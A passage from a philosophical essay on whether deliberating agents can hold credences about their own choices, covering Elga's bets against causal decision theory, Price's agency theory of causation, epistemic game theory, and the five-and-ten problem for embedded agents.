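Tonight red scores 10 and white scores 14, so the program orders white. Now suppose that it can store beliefs, and that it has these before it reaches step 2:

- My order is already fixed, by this computation.
- If red scores highest, I will order red.
- If white scores highest, I will order white.

All three beliefs are true, so they can't contradict one another. The program also satisfies both of Pereboom's conditions. It isn't certain of either order, because it hasn't calculated the scores, and it believes its order will depend on them. The belief that its order is fixed gives it no reason to skip step 2, since that step is part of what fixes the order.

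Van Inwagen could reply that the program doesn't really deliberate, because it doesn't believe that it could order red given the past and the laws. Chevarie-Cossette, in *Sceptical Deliberations*, also argues that someone who thinks she lacks true alternatives can't deliberate entirely rationally, because deliberating is connected with deciding. But none of the three steps uses a belief in such alternatives, so these critics need to explain what a chooser would use that belief for.

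In *Free Will – Even for Robots*, John McCarthy (2000), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, works out a sense of "can" that suits such programs. He describes three linked machines, one of which acts as a counter that starts at 0. The first machine's rules make it send a 2, so the counter jumps to 2 and never shows 1. To find out what the first machine *can* do, McCarthy cuts its output wire and asks what would happen if other signals came along the wire. A signal of 1 would make the counter show 1, so he says the machine can make the counter show 1, but won't. The remaining machine can't, because its signals only add to the 2. McCarthy thinks this is roughly the right notion for a robot that decides by reasoning, since such a robot hasn't yet computed what it will do.

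McCarthy (2005) adds in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* that the deterministic mechanism uses a non-deterministic theory as a computational device. Step 2 of the wine program relies on such a theory, because it treats the order as undetermined.

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives a similar answer to the objection that a machine can't make choices because it couldn't have done anything else. A decision algorithm has to work out the consequences of several different outputs before it produces one. Yudkowsky counts this as a real choice, whether or not a different output was physically possible.

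The program can even do without uncertainty. Suppose we add the belief "I will order white" at the start. Step 2 doesn't consult that belief, so the program still scores both wines and orders white. If we add "I will order red" instead, it still orders white, and the belief is false. (Certainty does cause trouble for programs that choose by proving theorems about their own acts.)

### What to hold fixed

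The program scores red under the supposition that it orders red, although its code and inputs lead it to order white. If determinism is true, anyone who considers acting otherwise makes a similar supposition. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) takes an example from Cian Dorr, who didn't blink a moment ago. Under determinism, if he had blinked, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different, and both sound strange. For most choices it doesn't matter which would have differed, since neither affects how the wine tastes, for example. But Ahmed devised bets for which it does matter, and in 2022 Adam Elga used bets of this kind in a proof against causal decision theory.

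Suppose you are 90% confident that D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, is true. You can bet on D by raising your hand or against it by leaving your hand down, and you win $100 if you bet correctly. It seems obvious that you should raise your hand.

The bet on the past depends on H, the proposition that the universe began in a state that, according to D, results in you raising your hand now.

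| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Leave it down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is Newcomb's problem with the laws of nature as the predictor. A causal decision theorist leaves her hand down because she can't affect how the universe began.

Elga proves that no single set of credences supports both choices. If you raise your hand, D can be true only if H is. If you leave it down, D and H can't both be true. If you hold the laws fixed, so that D is 90% likely whatever you do, H is at least 90% likely if you raise your hand and at most 10% likely if you don't. In the bet on the past, raising your hand is then worth at least $900,000 and leaving it down at most $101,000, so you raise it, like someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

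Suppose instead that you hold the past fixed, so that H is, say, 50% likely whatever you do. If you raise your hand, D is at most 50% likely, because it requires H. If you leave it down, D is at least 50% likely to be false, because H rules it out. Betting on D is now worth at most $50 and betting against it at least $50, so you have no reason to bet on laws you are 90% sure of. The same happens for any probability of H. With subscripts for the act you are supposing,

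P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H) = P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not-D)

Joyce replied to Ahmed in 2016 that if D is true, one of your options is physically impossible, so you aren't really facing a decision. He concluded that you can ignore cases where D is true. But in the bet on the laws, leaving your hand down is the only act that pays if D is false, so following this advice would seem to mean betting against D.

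### Laws as predictors

Fusco's answer relies on your changing expectations about what you will do. Fusco treats the laws as a predictor that is always right. You are certain that the true laws predict whatever you will do, but you don't know what D predicts because you don't know exactly how the universe began. Your credence in H therefore depends on what you expect to do. If you are 90% confident in D whatever you do, and 20% confident that you will raise your hand, your credence that D and H are both true is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If you become 95% confident that you will raise your hand, it rises to 0.855.

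If the strong thesis is right and you are sure of D, you lack credences not only about what your hand will do but also about the beginning of the universe. A defender could fairly answer that your only opinion about H came from your expectations about your hand.

Elga's proof assumes that you use the same credences for both bets. Fusco rejects this assumption because a prize can change what you expect to do. If you are offered the bet on the laws, you may become confident that you will raise your hand, and so that H is true. If you are offered the bet on the past, you become confident that you will leave it down, and so that H is false. Your credences when you act then differ between the two cases, even if they started the same.

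You can't have both sets of credences if someone offers you both bets at once. Fusco replies that combining the prizes creates a new problem, in which you weigh what you could win by betting on D against the $1,000 for leaving your hand down. If the bet on D paid $2,000 instead of $100, she would say you may raise your hand.

She illustrates the change in credences with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75% confident that she will stay there tonight. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go there. Staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has one of $3.75, so she grows more confident that she will stay. In a second problem, a small version of Newcomb's, the predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus whatever he expected. Here she grows confident that she will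 go. But she would make both choices with her original credence of 75%, so the example doesn't show that revising credences can reconcile choices that no single set of credences supports.

It is also hard to see how revising them helps with the bet on the laws. The inequalities above are true whatever you expect to do, as long as you hold the past fixed. Suppose you have become certain that you will raise your hand. You are still 90% sure of D, so you are at least 90% sure of H. Now consider leaving your hand down. If H is true, D would have to be false, so betting against D is worth at least $90, and betting on it is worth no more than that. Fusco says that her approach doesn't need to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different. But you have to let the past vary with your act to prefer the bet on D, and a causal decision theorist has to hold the past fixed for the bet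 on the past.

An evidential decision theorist doesn't have this problem, because she considers only what each act would be evidence for. She raises her hand in both cases. A causal decision theorist who wants to bet on well-supported laws seems forced to accept that, in some sense, how the universe began depends on whether she raises her hand.

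## Causation from the chooser's point of view

Huw Price thinks the direction of causation comes from the position of someone who is choosing, an idea he takes from Ramsey. It sounds absurd that how the universe began could depend on whether you raise your hand today, and Price thinks this is partly because people regard the direction of causation as a feature of the world that has nothing to do with them.

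In *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 paper still unpublished when he died the next year, Ramsey calls one's present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". He meant that to you, as you choose, your act affects only the probability of the future. He didn't mean that it has no causes, and to other people, or to you tomorrow, it may be a sign of what happened before it. Ramsey used this to explain how the past differs from the future. You can know about the past without knowing your present intentions, as the diner can know what she had for lunch without knowing what she will order tonight.

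Some philosophers look for the direction of causation in statistical patterns instead. For example, two effects of one cause tend to occur together, while two causes of one effect usually don't. Price rejected this approach in *The Direction of Causation* (1992). He argued that people supply the direction themselves, by treating their acts as statistically independent of everything except what they come to call the effects. Price has since added that any explanation of why we can't affect the past must mention that agents are themselves asymmetric in time.

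### Setting the needle by hand

In 1993 Peter Menzies and Price turned this into a theory of causation, the agency theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, it belongs to a family of theories that start from the commonsense idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. In Menzies and Price's version, A causes B if a free agent could use A as an effective means to B. A is an effective means if, from the agent's standpoint, doing A makes B more probable.

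Suppose the air pressure is low on 30% of days. A storm follows 80% of those days and 10% of the others. A barometer reads low exactly when the pressure is low, unless someone moves the needle.

| | Probability of a storm |
|---|---|
| The needle reads low by itself | 0.8 |
| The needle reads high by itself | 0.1 |
| You set the needle low | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 |
| You set the needle high | 0.31 |

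A low barometer reading is excellent evidence of a storm, but setting the needle yourself gives you no evidence about the weather, so a low reading doesn't cause storms. If you could lower the air pressure itself, the probability of a storm would rise from 0.31 to 0.8, so low pressure does cause them.

### Why the act must not be a clue to its own causes

The example depends on whose probabilities we use. Suppose low pressure makes your knee ache and the ache makes you fidget, so you set the needle low on 60% of low-pressure days and on 20% of other days. A neighbour who knows this and sees you set the needle low should be 56% confident that the pressure is low, because 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.5625. Her credence in a storm should then be about 0.49. If the theory used her probabilities, it would imply that setting the needle low causes storms.

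Menzies and Price therefore use what they call agent probabilities. You work these out by supposing that the act is free and starts with you, with no earlier history, so it can't be a sign of the pressure. But the act does have a history, which includes your knee, and it is fair to ask what justifies ignoring it.

Christopher Hitchcock suggested that we might regard this independence as a kind of fiction that people rely on when they think of themselves as free. Another answer is the "tickle defence". Levi was among the first to propose it, and Eells's suggestion about Death in Damascus is based on it. If you notice the ache, touching the barometer tells you nothing more about the pressure, but the defence fails if you don't notice it. Lewis accepted the defence for fully rational agents with perfect self-knowledge, but thought decision theory should advise everyone else too.

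The strong thesis would also help. Suppose you treated your act as evidence in the way your neighbour does, and your overall credence in low pressure was 0.3. As with the diner's headache, this would fix your credence that you will set the needle, in this case at about 0.32. If the strong thesis is right, you can't have that credence while you are choosing, so you have to give up either your opinion about the pressure or treating your act as evidence about it. So if you keep your opinion about a past event, you have to treat your act as independent of it.

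But the agency theory doesn't need the strong thesis. You could be 32% confident that you will set the needle and still think low pressure is no more likely if you do. The theory restricts what your act is evidence for, but leaves open how probable you think the act is.

### No evidence, or evidence that authority trumps

Price nevertheless accepts the strong thesis, and he has offered two arguments for it. In the first, from 2007, he corrected the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who held that there is evidence about how people will choose but that they should ignore it when choosing. Price replied that there is no such evidence from the chooser's own perspective. If credences should reflect evidence, the chooser should have no credence about what she will choose.

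Hájek denies that the chooser lacks evidence about what she will choose. She knows how she chose in similar situations and how people like her choose, and she can feel a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Even without evidence, she could keep a probability she assigned long before the choice came up. Someone in a maze who has no idea whether to go left or right might reasonably start by giving each a probability of one half. Hájek also doubts that Ramsey's remark supports Price. At most it implies that the chooser can't use evidence from the past that is available to other people, and Ramsey was happy to assign probabilities without evidence.

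Price's second argument is that an agent has special authority over her own acts, which "trumps" any prediction of them and leaves it unjustified. Hájek again answers that the agent knows more than any onlooker, so if she has this authority, the onlookers rather than the agent should lack credences about her acts.

That reply treats her authority as extra information, whereas Price seems to mean a power. He draws a comparison with Michael Dummett's argument about affecting the past. Suppose a dancer claims that dancing today can make yesterday's hunt a success. If she can find out how the hunt went before she decides whether to dance, she can dance when it failed or refuse when it succeeded, and so break the supposed connection. Dummett concluded that she can coherently believe she affects a past event only if she can't find out about it before deciding. Price thinks that a claim to know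 a chooser's decision in advance fails in the same way, because she could always make it false by acting differently.

But the diner can be confident that she won't drink petrol, even though she could. Her ability to make a prediction false gives her a reason to distrust it only if she might use that ability.

### Newcomb's problem as backward causation

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) makes more use of the comparison with Dummett, to support a new answer to Newcomb's problem. Price starts with a free bet on a fair coin that pays $100 if you correctly bet on heads and $50 if you correctly bet on tails. Then someone with a working crystal ball tells you that when you bet on this coin, it lands tails 99% of the time.

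Betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25 if you use the known chance, but $1 and $49.50 if you use the crystal ball's prediction. The Principal Principle exempts inadmissible information of this kind, so on Lewis's view you should rely on the prediction and bet on tails. But if you are also free not to bet, the prediction applies only if you bet. Lewis's version of causal decision theory excludes evidence that depends on your act in this way, so it uses the 50% chance and favours heads. Lewis admitted that he had no firm views about such cases. Price thinks they show that Lewis let evidence overrule chance but not causation, without a good reason for the difference.

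Ned Hall had proposed a tidier view of chance, which treats it as an expert at weighing evidence. On this view, if the crystal ball is reliable, the chance of tails was never really 50%. Price takes the same approach to causation. For Price, B depends causally on A if an expert, advising you from your position as the chooser, would treat your doing A as changing the probability of B. If, from that position, taking one box is still evidence that the $1 million is there, then taking it causes the predictor to have put the money there. Causal and evidential decision theory then both recommend taking one box. Two-boxers usually tell the one-boxer that she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both, but Price's one-boxer thinks she would have had only the $1,000.

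Price doesn't insist on this use of the word "cause". Someone may reserve the word for ordinary cases, but should then accept that in a few strange cases the rational choice doesn't follow causation.

This might seem to imply that people can change their genes. In a standard example, a gene makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, so smoking is a sign of the gene. Price's test is to imagine assigning people to smoke or not by lottery. The gene would be equally common in both groups, so a person who is choosing shouldn't treat smoking as evidence that she has it, and if she enjoys smoking she may as well smoke. (In the example, smoking itself is harmless.)

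If a lottery instead assigned people to take one box or two, the one-boxers would still get rich only if the predictor could foresee the lottery's result, which a predictor who studies people's psychology couldn't do. Price therefore recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is at all realistic, as Neal also does, and one box only when the predictor is something like a seer. The lottery test isn't perfect, since a hidden common cause might influence the lottery too, and in Nozick's version the predictor punishes people who choose at random.

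The bet on how the universe began passes Price's test, although he doesn't discuss it. If a deterministic theory of the laws is true, it applies to lotteries too, so people who were chosen by lottery to raise their hands would still find that the universe had begun in the matching state. On Price's view, you should raise your hand in both of Elga's bets, and it is no longer absurd to say that the past depends on whether you do. You couldn't have found out the exact initial state beforehand, so Dummett's condition holds.

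A two-boxer will object that Price has only changed what "cause" means. Price replies by asking why causation in the two-boxer's sense should guide anyone's choices. Lewis called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked", and Price takes this as an admission that two-boxers have no answer. But a deadlock is no better for one-boxers. A friend who can see into the opaque box knows that, whatever it contains, you will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Price can say that the friend's position isn't yours, and that if she told you what she saw, your choice would stop being evidence about what the box contains. He would still have to explain why you should follow the evidence from your own position when you know that a better-informed friend would advise you to take both boxes.

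### Pills, earthquakes and people

The agency theory also faces objections unrelated to Newcomb's problem. The oldest is that the theory is circular, because "bringing about" is itself a causal notion. Menzies and Price answer that people learn this notion from experience, by doing one thing and thereby achieving another, much as they learn "red" by seeing red things rather than from a definition.

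This explains how people could acquire the notion, but specifying which acts count is still a problem for the theory. Suppose a doctor freely gives patients a pill, and they recover because her attention cheers them up. Giving the pill makes recovery more probable, but the drug in it does nothing. To exclude such cases, the theory has to require that the act affects recovery only through the drug, which is a causal condition. James Woodward builds such a condition into his theory and doesn't claim to define causation in non-causal terms.

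Earthquakes raise another difficulty, since nobody can make continental plates slip. Menzies and Price reply that people can produce similar events in models, and that the real earthquake shares the features that make the models work. Woodward objects that a model in a laboratory differs from a fault line in countless ways. The model has to be similar in the respects that cause earthquakes, and we can't identify those respects without assuming the notion of causation that the theory set out to explain. Price's later formula avoids models by appealing to what an expert would expect if she *were* to bring about the slip. But she can't learn what to expect from anyone's experience of acting, so she has to rely on geology.

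In *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse*, Siriwardena argues that agency can't account for all the conditions under which people talk about causes, especially when they say one particular event caused another. For example, slicing a golf shot makes a hole in one less likely, but if the ball then bounces off a tree into the hole, the slice was still one of the causes of the hole in one.

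Woodward also thinks the theory gives human action a special status it doesn't deserve, since earthquakes had causes before there were people. Price agrees that they did, and compares his view of causation with Lewis's view of chance. Lewis holds that there were chances before any creature had credences, but that we can explain what chance is only by its role in guiding credences. In a later reply to Woodward, Price concedes that the 1993 theory left out some things Woodward rightly stressed, but maintains that the theory's subjectivity survives.

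### A machine that learns what its acts do

The agents in the theory don't have to be human. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a machine with actuators that act on its surroundings, sensors that respond to them, a memory, and a component that learns how the actuator and sensor records are related. They distinguish actuators from sensors by the direction of energy transfer, since an actuator does work on the world and the world does work on a sensor. This distinction offers a way to define "doing" without using the word "cause", which also bears on the circularity objection.

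In their simplest example, the machine fires particles at a small hill. Low-energy particles roll back, and high-energy ones go over the top and are lost. In *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, a revised version of the paper, Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans (2023) give the machine a learning rule that lowers the probability of a high-energy shot each time a particle fails to return. If that probability starts at 0.5 and falls by a tenth of its current value with each loss, it is about 0.17 after ten losses. The machine comes to fire mostly low-energy particles, which is the effective way to get them back.

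Sensors alone wouldn't be enough for a machine to learn causal relations. A rover on Mars could detect that light and temperature rise and fall together, but not whether either one causes the other. Milburn and colleagues go further and identify causal relations with the machine's learned settings. This is surprising, since the hill would turn back slow particles whether or not a machine had learned anything about it. The more modest claim, that a machine with no human experience of agency can learn which of its acts are effective, is enough to answer the charge that only humans could have a causal perspective.

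In the 2020 paper, Milburn and Shrapnel also consider what would happen if time ran backwards, so that actuators and sensors swapped roles. They speculate that no such machine could use what it learns to tell which way time runs in the universe at large. This fits Price's view that the direction of causation comes from the agent.

Milburn and Shrapnel acknowledge that their model doesn't settle whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own actions, a deficiency Price pointed out to them. In another of their examples, the machine sets two switches at random and learns which of 16 possible rules connects them to a sensor. Its settings are independent of the past, as the agency theory requires, but only because they are random, and Milburn and Shrapnel accept that such actions are hardly under the machine's control. The machine learns what its actions do without estimating which one it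 will take next. It would learn just as well if someone added a counter that recorded how often it had chosen each setting and used the totals to predict the next one.

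## Whether players know their own strategies

In a game, what a player should do depends on what the others will do, and they are trying to predict her too. A driver who meets another car on a narrow road may need to estimate how likely the other driver thinks she is to swerve. The strong thesis allows this estimate, because it is a belief about his beliefs. But the standard models of players' beliefs also assign her beliefs about her own strategy.

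These models belong to epistemic game theory, which studies how players choose given what they know and believe about the game and one another. A table of payoffs leaves out the players' beliefs, so theorists add a set of possible states of the world. Each state specifies what every player does and which states each player considers possible. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that these models normally assume a player is certain of her own choice. If she swerves in one state, she also swerves in every state she considers possible there.

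A state of the world has to include each player's act because the other players are uncertain about it. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, explains that the model describes the game from the viewpoint of an outside observer who doesn't know what anyone will do. Including the players' acts therefore doesn't limit their freedom to choose.

### A signal in Chicken

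Aumann uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers, here Ann and Bob, head towards each other. Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on. In a third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3, independently of the other. Each driver's expected payoff is then 4⅔, and they crash one time in nine.

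They can do better with a correlated equilibrium, in which each player acts on private information that may be related to the others'. Suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and gives each driver only his or her own instruction. If Ann's instruction is to swerve, Bob is equally likely to have either instruction. Assuming that he obeys, her options are worth:

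- Swerve: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4
- Drive on: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5

If her instruction is to drive on, she knows Bob's is to swerve, so driving on is worth 7 to her and swerving is worth 6. She should obey whichever instruction she gets, and so should Bob. Each can expect (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

Aumann proves that correlated equilibria don't need a correlating device. Suppose the players have a common prior, meaning that their credences differ only because their information differs. Suppose also that their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that they are all rational, they all know this, they all know that they all know it, and so on. Then the probabilities of their combined acts form a correlated equilibrium.

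### Before the signal, after it and after choosing

Before Ann receives the signal, her credence that she will swerve is 2/3, because she expects to obey it and she swerves in two of the three outcomes. Levi thinks people can predict their later choices, so he could accept this credence if she isn't yet deciding what to do.

The strong thesis applies once she has the signal and is choosing. If the signal is to swerve, she compares expected payoffs of 4 and 3.5, using her credence about what Bob will do but none about what she will do. After she chooses, she is certain that she will swerve, which the thesis also allows.

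Aumann's model has no separate stage between the signal and the choice. *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* describes standard knowledge models as representing each player's beliefs after he has privately selected a strategy. On this reading, the players' certainty about their own strategies doesn't conflict with even the weak thesis, because they have finished deliberating.

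The stages also differ in what Ann's act is evidence for. Before the signal, she is certain that Bob will swerve given that she drives on, because she will drive on only if the device has told him to swerve. Given that she swerves, her credence that he will too is only 0.5. Her expected payoff is therefore 7 given that she drives on and 4 given that she swerves. This doesn't give her a reason to drive on whatever the signal. Once she has the signal to swerve, driving on would give her no further evidence about Bob, and her expected payoff from it would be 3.5, compared with 4 from swerving. Aumann says that a player is really conditioning on the information that leads her to make her choice, not on the choice itself.

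### Whose prior it is

Levi objects that a common prior gives each player probabilities for every combination of acts, and so for her own acts. Ann's probability of 2/3 seems harmless if she has it only before she starts to choose. Liu (2013), in *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with Indeterminate Probabilities*, is stricter and also excludes probabilities for players' future acts, partly because of a betting argument like Levi's. Liu also points out that Aumann's players are assumed to follow Savage's theory, which doesn't assign probabilities to acts.

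In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), Gaifman reaches the same conclusions as Levi and Spohn from a ban on circularity in choices. The ban is modelled on those that Bertrand Russell and others used to avoid logical paradoxes, and in Gaifman's theory it limits which prior probabilities an agent may have.

Liu proposes treating the probabilities over whole states as the theorist's, and giving each player credences only about the others. Aumann's mathematics mostly allows this. For Ann to obey the signal to swerve, the following must hold:

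P(both swerve) × (6 − 7) + P(only Ann swerves) × (2 − 0) ≥ 0

When both probabilities are 1/3, the left side is −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3, so she should obey. Dividing by the probability that she swerves turns the two probabilities into her credences about Bob after she gets the signal, and doesn't change whether the inequality holds. An observer can therefore show that the probabilities form a correlated equilibrium even if Ann has no credence in her own act.

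She can't share all of the observer's opinions, though. Let A be Ann's swerving and B be Bob's. The common prior makes each driver 50% likely to swerve given that the other swerves, and certain to swerve given that the other drives on. If Ann accepts these figures for both of them, the method Rabinowicz used to recover unconditional credences gives

P(A) = 1 − P(B)/2 and P(B) = 1 − P(A)/2

so both probabilities are 2/3. To avoid a credence in her own swerving, she has to reject or suspend some of these figures. This means that Aumann's theorem still holds as a claim about an observer's probabilities, but it no longer explains them as a prior that the players share.

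If the players have different priors, the theorem still gives what Aumann calls a subjective correlated equilibrium, but this rules out very little. In his example, one player's gain is always the other's loss. With a common prior, rational players would each choose a cautious option, and one would win 1 from the other. With different priors, they may both prefer a gamble with a stake of 9. If each is two-thirds confident of winning, each expects to gain 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3, although they can't both be right.

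Doubts about common priors don't depend on the strong thesis. In their survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul are dissatisfied with epistemic justifications of Nash equilibrium and some other solutions, partly because of the common-prior assumption. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, weaken that assumption and still support correlated equilibrium. They require that an observer can't make a risk-free profit from bets the players' choices show they would accept. For instance, if Ann chooses to swerve, she should accept a bet on which she loses 1 if Bob swerves and wins 2 if he drives on, because these are the differences between her payoffs from swerving and from driving on. The bet is about Bob and applies only if she swerves, so it doesn't measure her credence that she will.

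### Believing that the others are rational

Levi also objects to common knowledge of rationality, because it implies that each player knows she is rational. That knowledge conflicts with the weak thesis if she can work out which of her options are rational.

Rabinowicz, following Frederic Schick, doubts that game theory needs such a strong assumption. Beliefs guide people's choices whether or not they are true, so common belief in rationality can replace common knowledge. But common belief still includes each player's belief that she is rational. Rabinowicz replaces it with what he calls mutual belief, in which everyone believes that everyone *else* is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. (Game theorists often use "mutual knowledge" differently, for anything that everyone knows, including facts about themselves.)

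An invented game shows how much players can work out from mutual belief. Ann chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Whatever Bob does, Bottom is worse for Ann than Middle. If Bob believes that Ann is rational, he expects Top or Middle and chooses Left, which gives him 2 instead of 1. If Ann believes that Bob is rational and that he believes she is rational, she expects Left and chooses Top. Game theorists call this method iterated elimination of dominated strategies. It relies on Ann's belief that Bob thinks she is rational, but she doesn't have to assume that he is right.

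It would be odd for Ann to follow this reasoning and have no opinion about whether Bob is right about her. But her choice doesn't depend on the assumption, so Rabinowicz has saved the method from Levi's objection. He admits that he doesn't know how to do the same for results that depend on common priors. Levi replied in 2007 that game theory may be able to do without both assumptions, but that the strong thesis makes it urgent to find out whether it can.

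### What players know in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, describe each player by a type, which consists of her action, her payoffs and her beliefs about the other players' types. They assume that she knows her own type, and therefore her own action. They consider this almost tautological because they think of actions as conscious choices. A player surely knows what she has consciously chosen, but it doesn't follow that she knew what she would choose, or had any credence about it, while she was choosing.

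In their terminology, a player knows something if she assigns it probability 1, and her conjecture is her credences about what the others will do. They prove that in a two-player game, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that they are both rational, and know each other's conjectures. This doesn't require common knowledge. The players also don't have to randomise, because the equilibrium probabilities represent what each player thinks about the other.

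Suppose that each driver in Chicken is two-thirds confident that the other will swerve, and that both know this. Swerving and driving on then have the same expected payoff for each driver, 4⅔, so either act is rational and neither driver has a reason to be more confident.

Suppose that Ann is only 50% confident that Bob will swerve, and Bob knows it. Swerving is then worth 4 to her and driving on 3.5. Bob knows that she is rational, so he is certain that she will swerve, and he should drive on. But Ann knows his conjecture and that he is rational, so she should be certain that he will drive on. Her 50% confidence is therefore inconsistent with the assumptions. This reasoning uses only what each driver believes about the other, so the two-player theorem doesn't require players to have beliefs about their own acts.

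With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger also need a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. The proof uses each player's knowledge of her own action to show that her action is statistically independent of everyone else's. Her conjecture about the others is the same whichever action she knows she is taking, so learning her action would not help predict theirs. If this knowledge is read as knowledge she has after choosing, it does not conflict with the strong thesis. The common prior raises the same difficulty as in Aumann's theorem, and the same solution is available, because the proof would also work if the prior were an observer's.

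### Leaving one's own choice open

These results are about players who have already chosen. Itzhak Gilboa thinks it is a mistake to use the same kind of model for someone who is still choosing. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players may cooperate or defect. Bonanno gives it these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
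| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

You get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if you and the other player are so alike that you are sure to make the same choice, you might reason that you should cooperate, because you get 2 if you both cooperate and only 1 if you both defect.

Gilboa (1993) argues in *Can Free Choice Be Known?* that this reasoning, whether or not it is right, points to a possible inconsistency in the standard ways of formalising knowledge and decision. If you know that you are rational and that rational players defect, then you know that you will defect, and therefore that the other player will too. Cooperating is incompatible with what you know, so you can't use the model to work out what would happen if you cooperated. Gilboa concludes that a model of choice shouldn't assume that people know their own choices.

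In the 1999 version, which Bonanno quotes, Gilboa limits this to the moment of choice. He allows that you can be sure you won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow, because he regards a future decision as one made by a different "agent" of the same person. But in his example, removing your knowledge of your own present choice isn't enough. If you are sure that you and the other player will choose alike, a credence about the other player's choice gives you one about your own, as in Hájek's case of the twins on holiday.

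Bonanno suggests that each state should include a player's beliefs *before* she chooses, along with the choice she then makes. Suppose Ann has the signal to swerve and is 50% confident that Bob will swerve, whatever she does. In one state she swerves, and in another she drives on with the same beliefs. We can call her rational in the first state and irrational in the second without attributing to her any prediction of her own act.

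In a standard model, Ann is certain that she swerves, so judging her choice requires knowing what she believes would have happened if she had driven on. The model doesn't specify this unless we add a rule. Aumann's definition of rationality compares her options while holding her beliefs about the others fixed. Bonanno observes that without this restriction, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational, because a player may believe that if she had defected, the other would have too.

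If we model Ann before she chooses, she doesn't have to suppose something she is certain is false. This leaves open whether her beliefs about Bob may vary with her own act, which is what the two sides disagree about in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Hypotheses, plans and detection

In Dov Samet's theory of hypothetical knowledge (1996), a player knows her own act, and the theory also describes what she would know if she learned something that she now knows to be false. For example, Ann may know that she is swerving, and the theory can still describe what she would know about Bob if she learned that she was driving on. Samet developed it for games in which players take turns, where a player's choice may depend on what people would think after a move that nobody expects her to make. Common knowledge that everyone is rational doesn't determine what they would think, so theorists need further assumptions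 to predict how such a game will go.

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Nicodemo De Vito (2021) give self-beliefs a larger role by treating a player's plan as her beliefs about what she will do. Her behaviour is a separate part of the state. She is rational if she acts as planned and her plan is optimal given her other beliefs. Separating plan from behaviour lets Bob consider whether Ann drove on deliberately or by mistake, which he couldn't do if the model included only her behaviour.

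A defender of the strong thesis could accept these beliefs if Ann forms them only when she settles on a plan. If the thesis excluded them even then, the theory would need another way to represent plans, such as intentions that aren't beliefs. Swerving would still be worth 4 and driving on 3.5.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass (2018) consider "translucent" players, whose changes of strategy others might detect before acting. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma Ann is 90% confident that Bob will cooperate if he notices nothing. Let *d* be the chance that he would detect a decision to defect and then defect himself. Her options are worth:

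- Cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8
- Defect: *d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) = 2.8 − 1.8*d*

She should cooperate if *d* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

Halpern and Pass show that belief in rationality rules out fewer strategies when players may be translucent. Players can exclude an option only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst of some other option. Cooperating can pay 2 and defecting can pay as little as 1, so players can't exclude cooperating. Their theory describes Ann as someone who already has a strategy and considers switching. But even if she is undecided, she can do the same calculation without any credence about which option she will choose, as long as she knows that her face will reveal a decision to defect.

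## Agents that prove facts about their own actions

The wine-ordering program described earlier scored each wine without trying to predict which one it would order. Some researchers have studied programs that can read their own source code and must deduce what would follow from each act. Such a program may be able to prove what it will do before acting, and this leads some of these programs to choose the worse option.

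### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about. It knows the code of that world, which pays 5 if the agent takes the 5 and 10 if it takes the 10. It also knows its own code:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
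2. If you find a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10.

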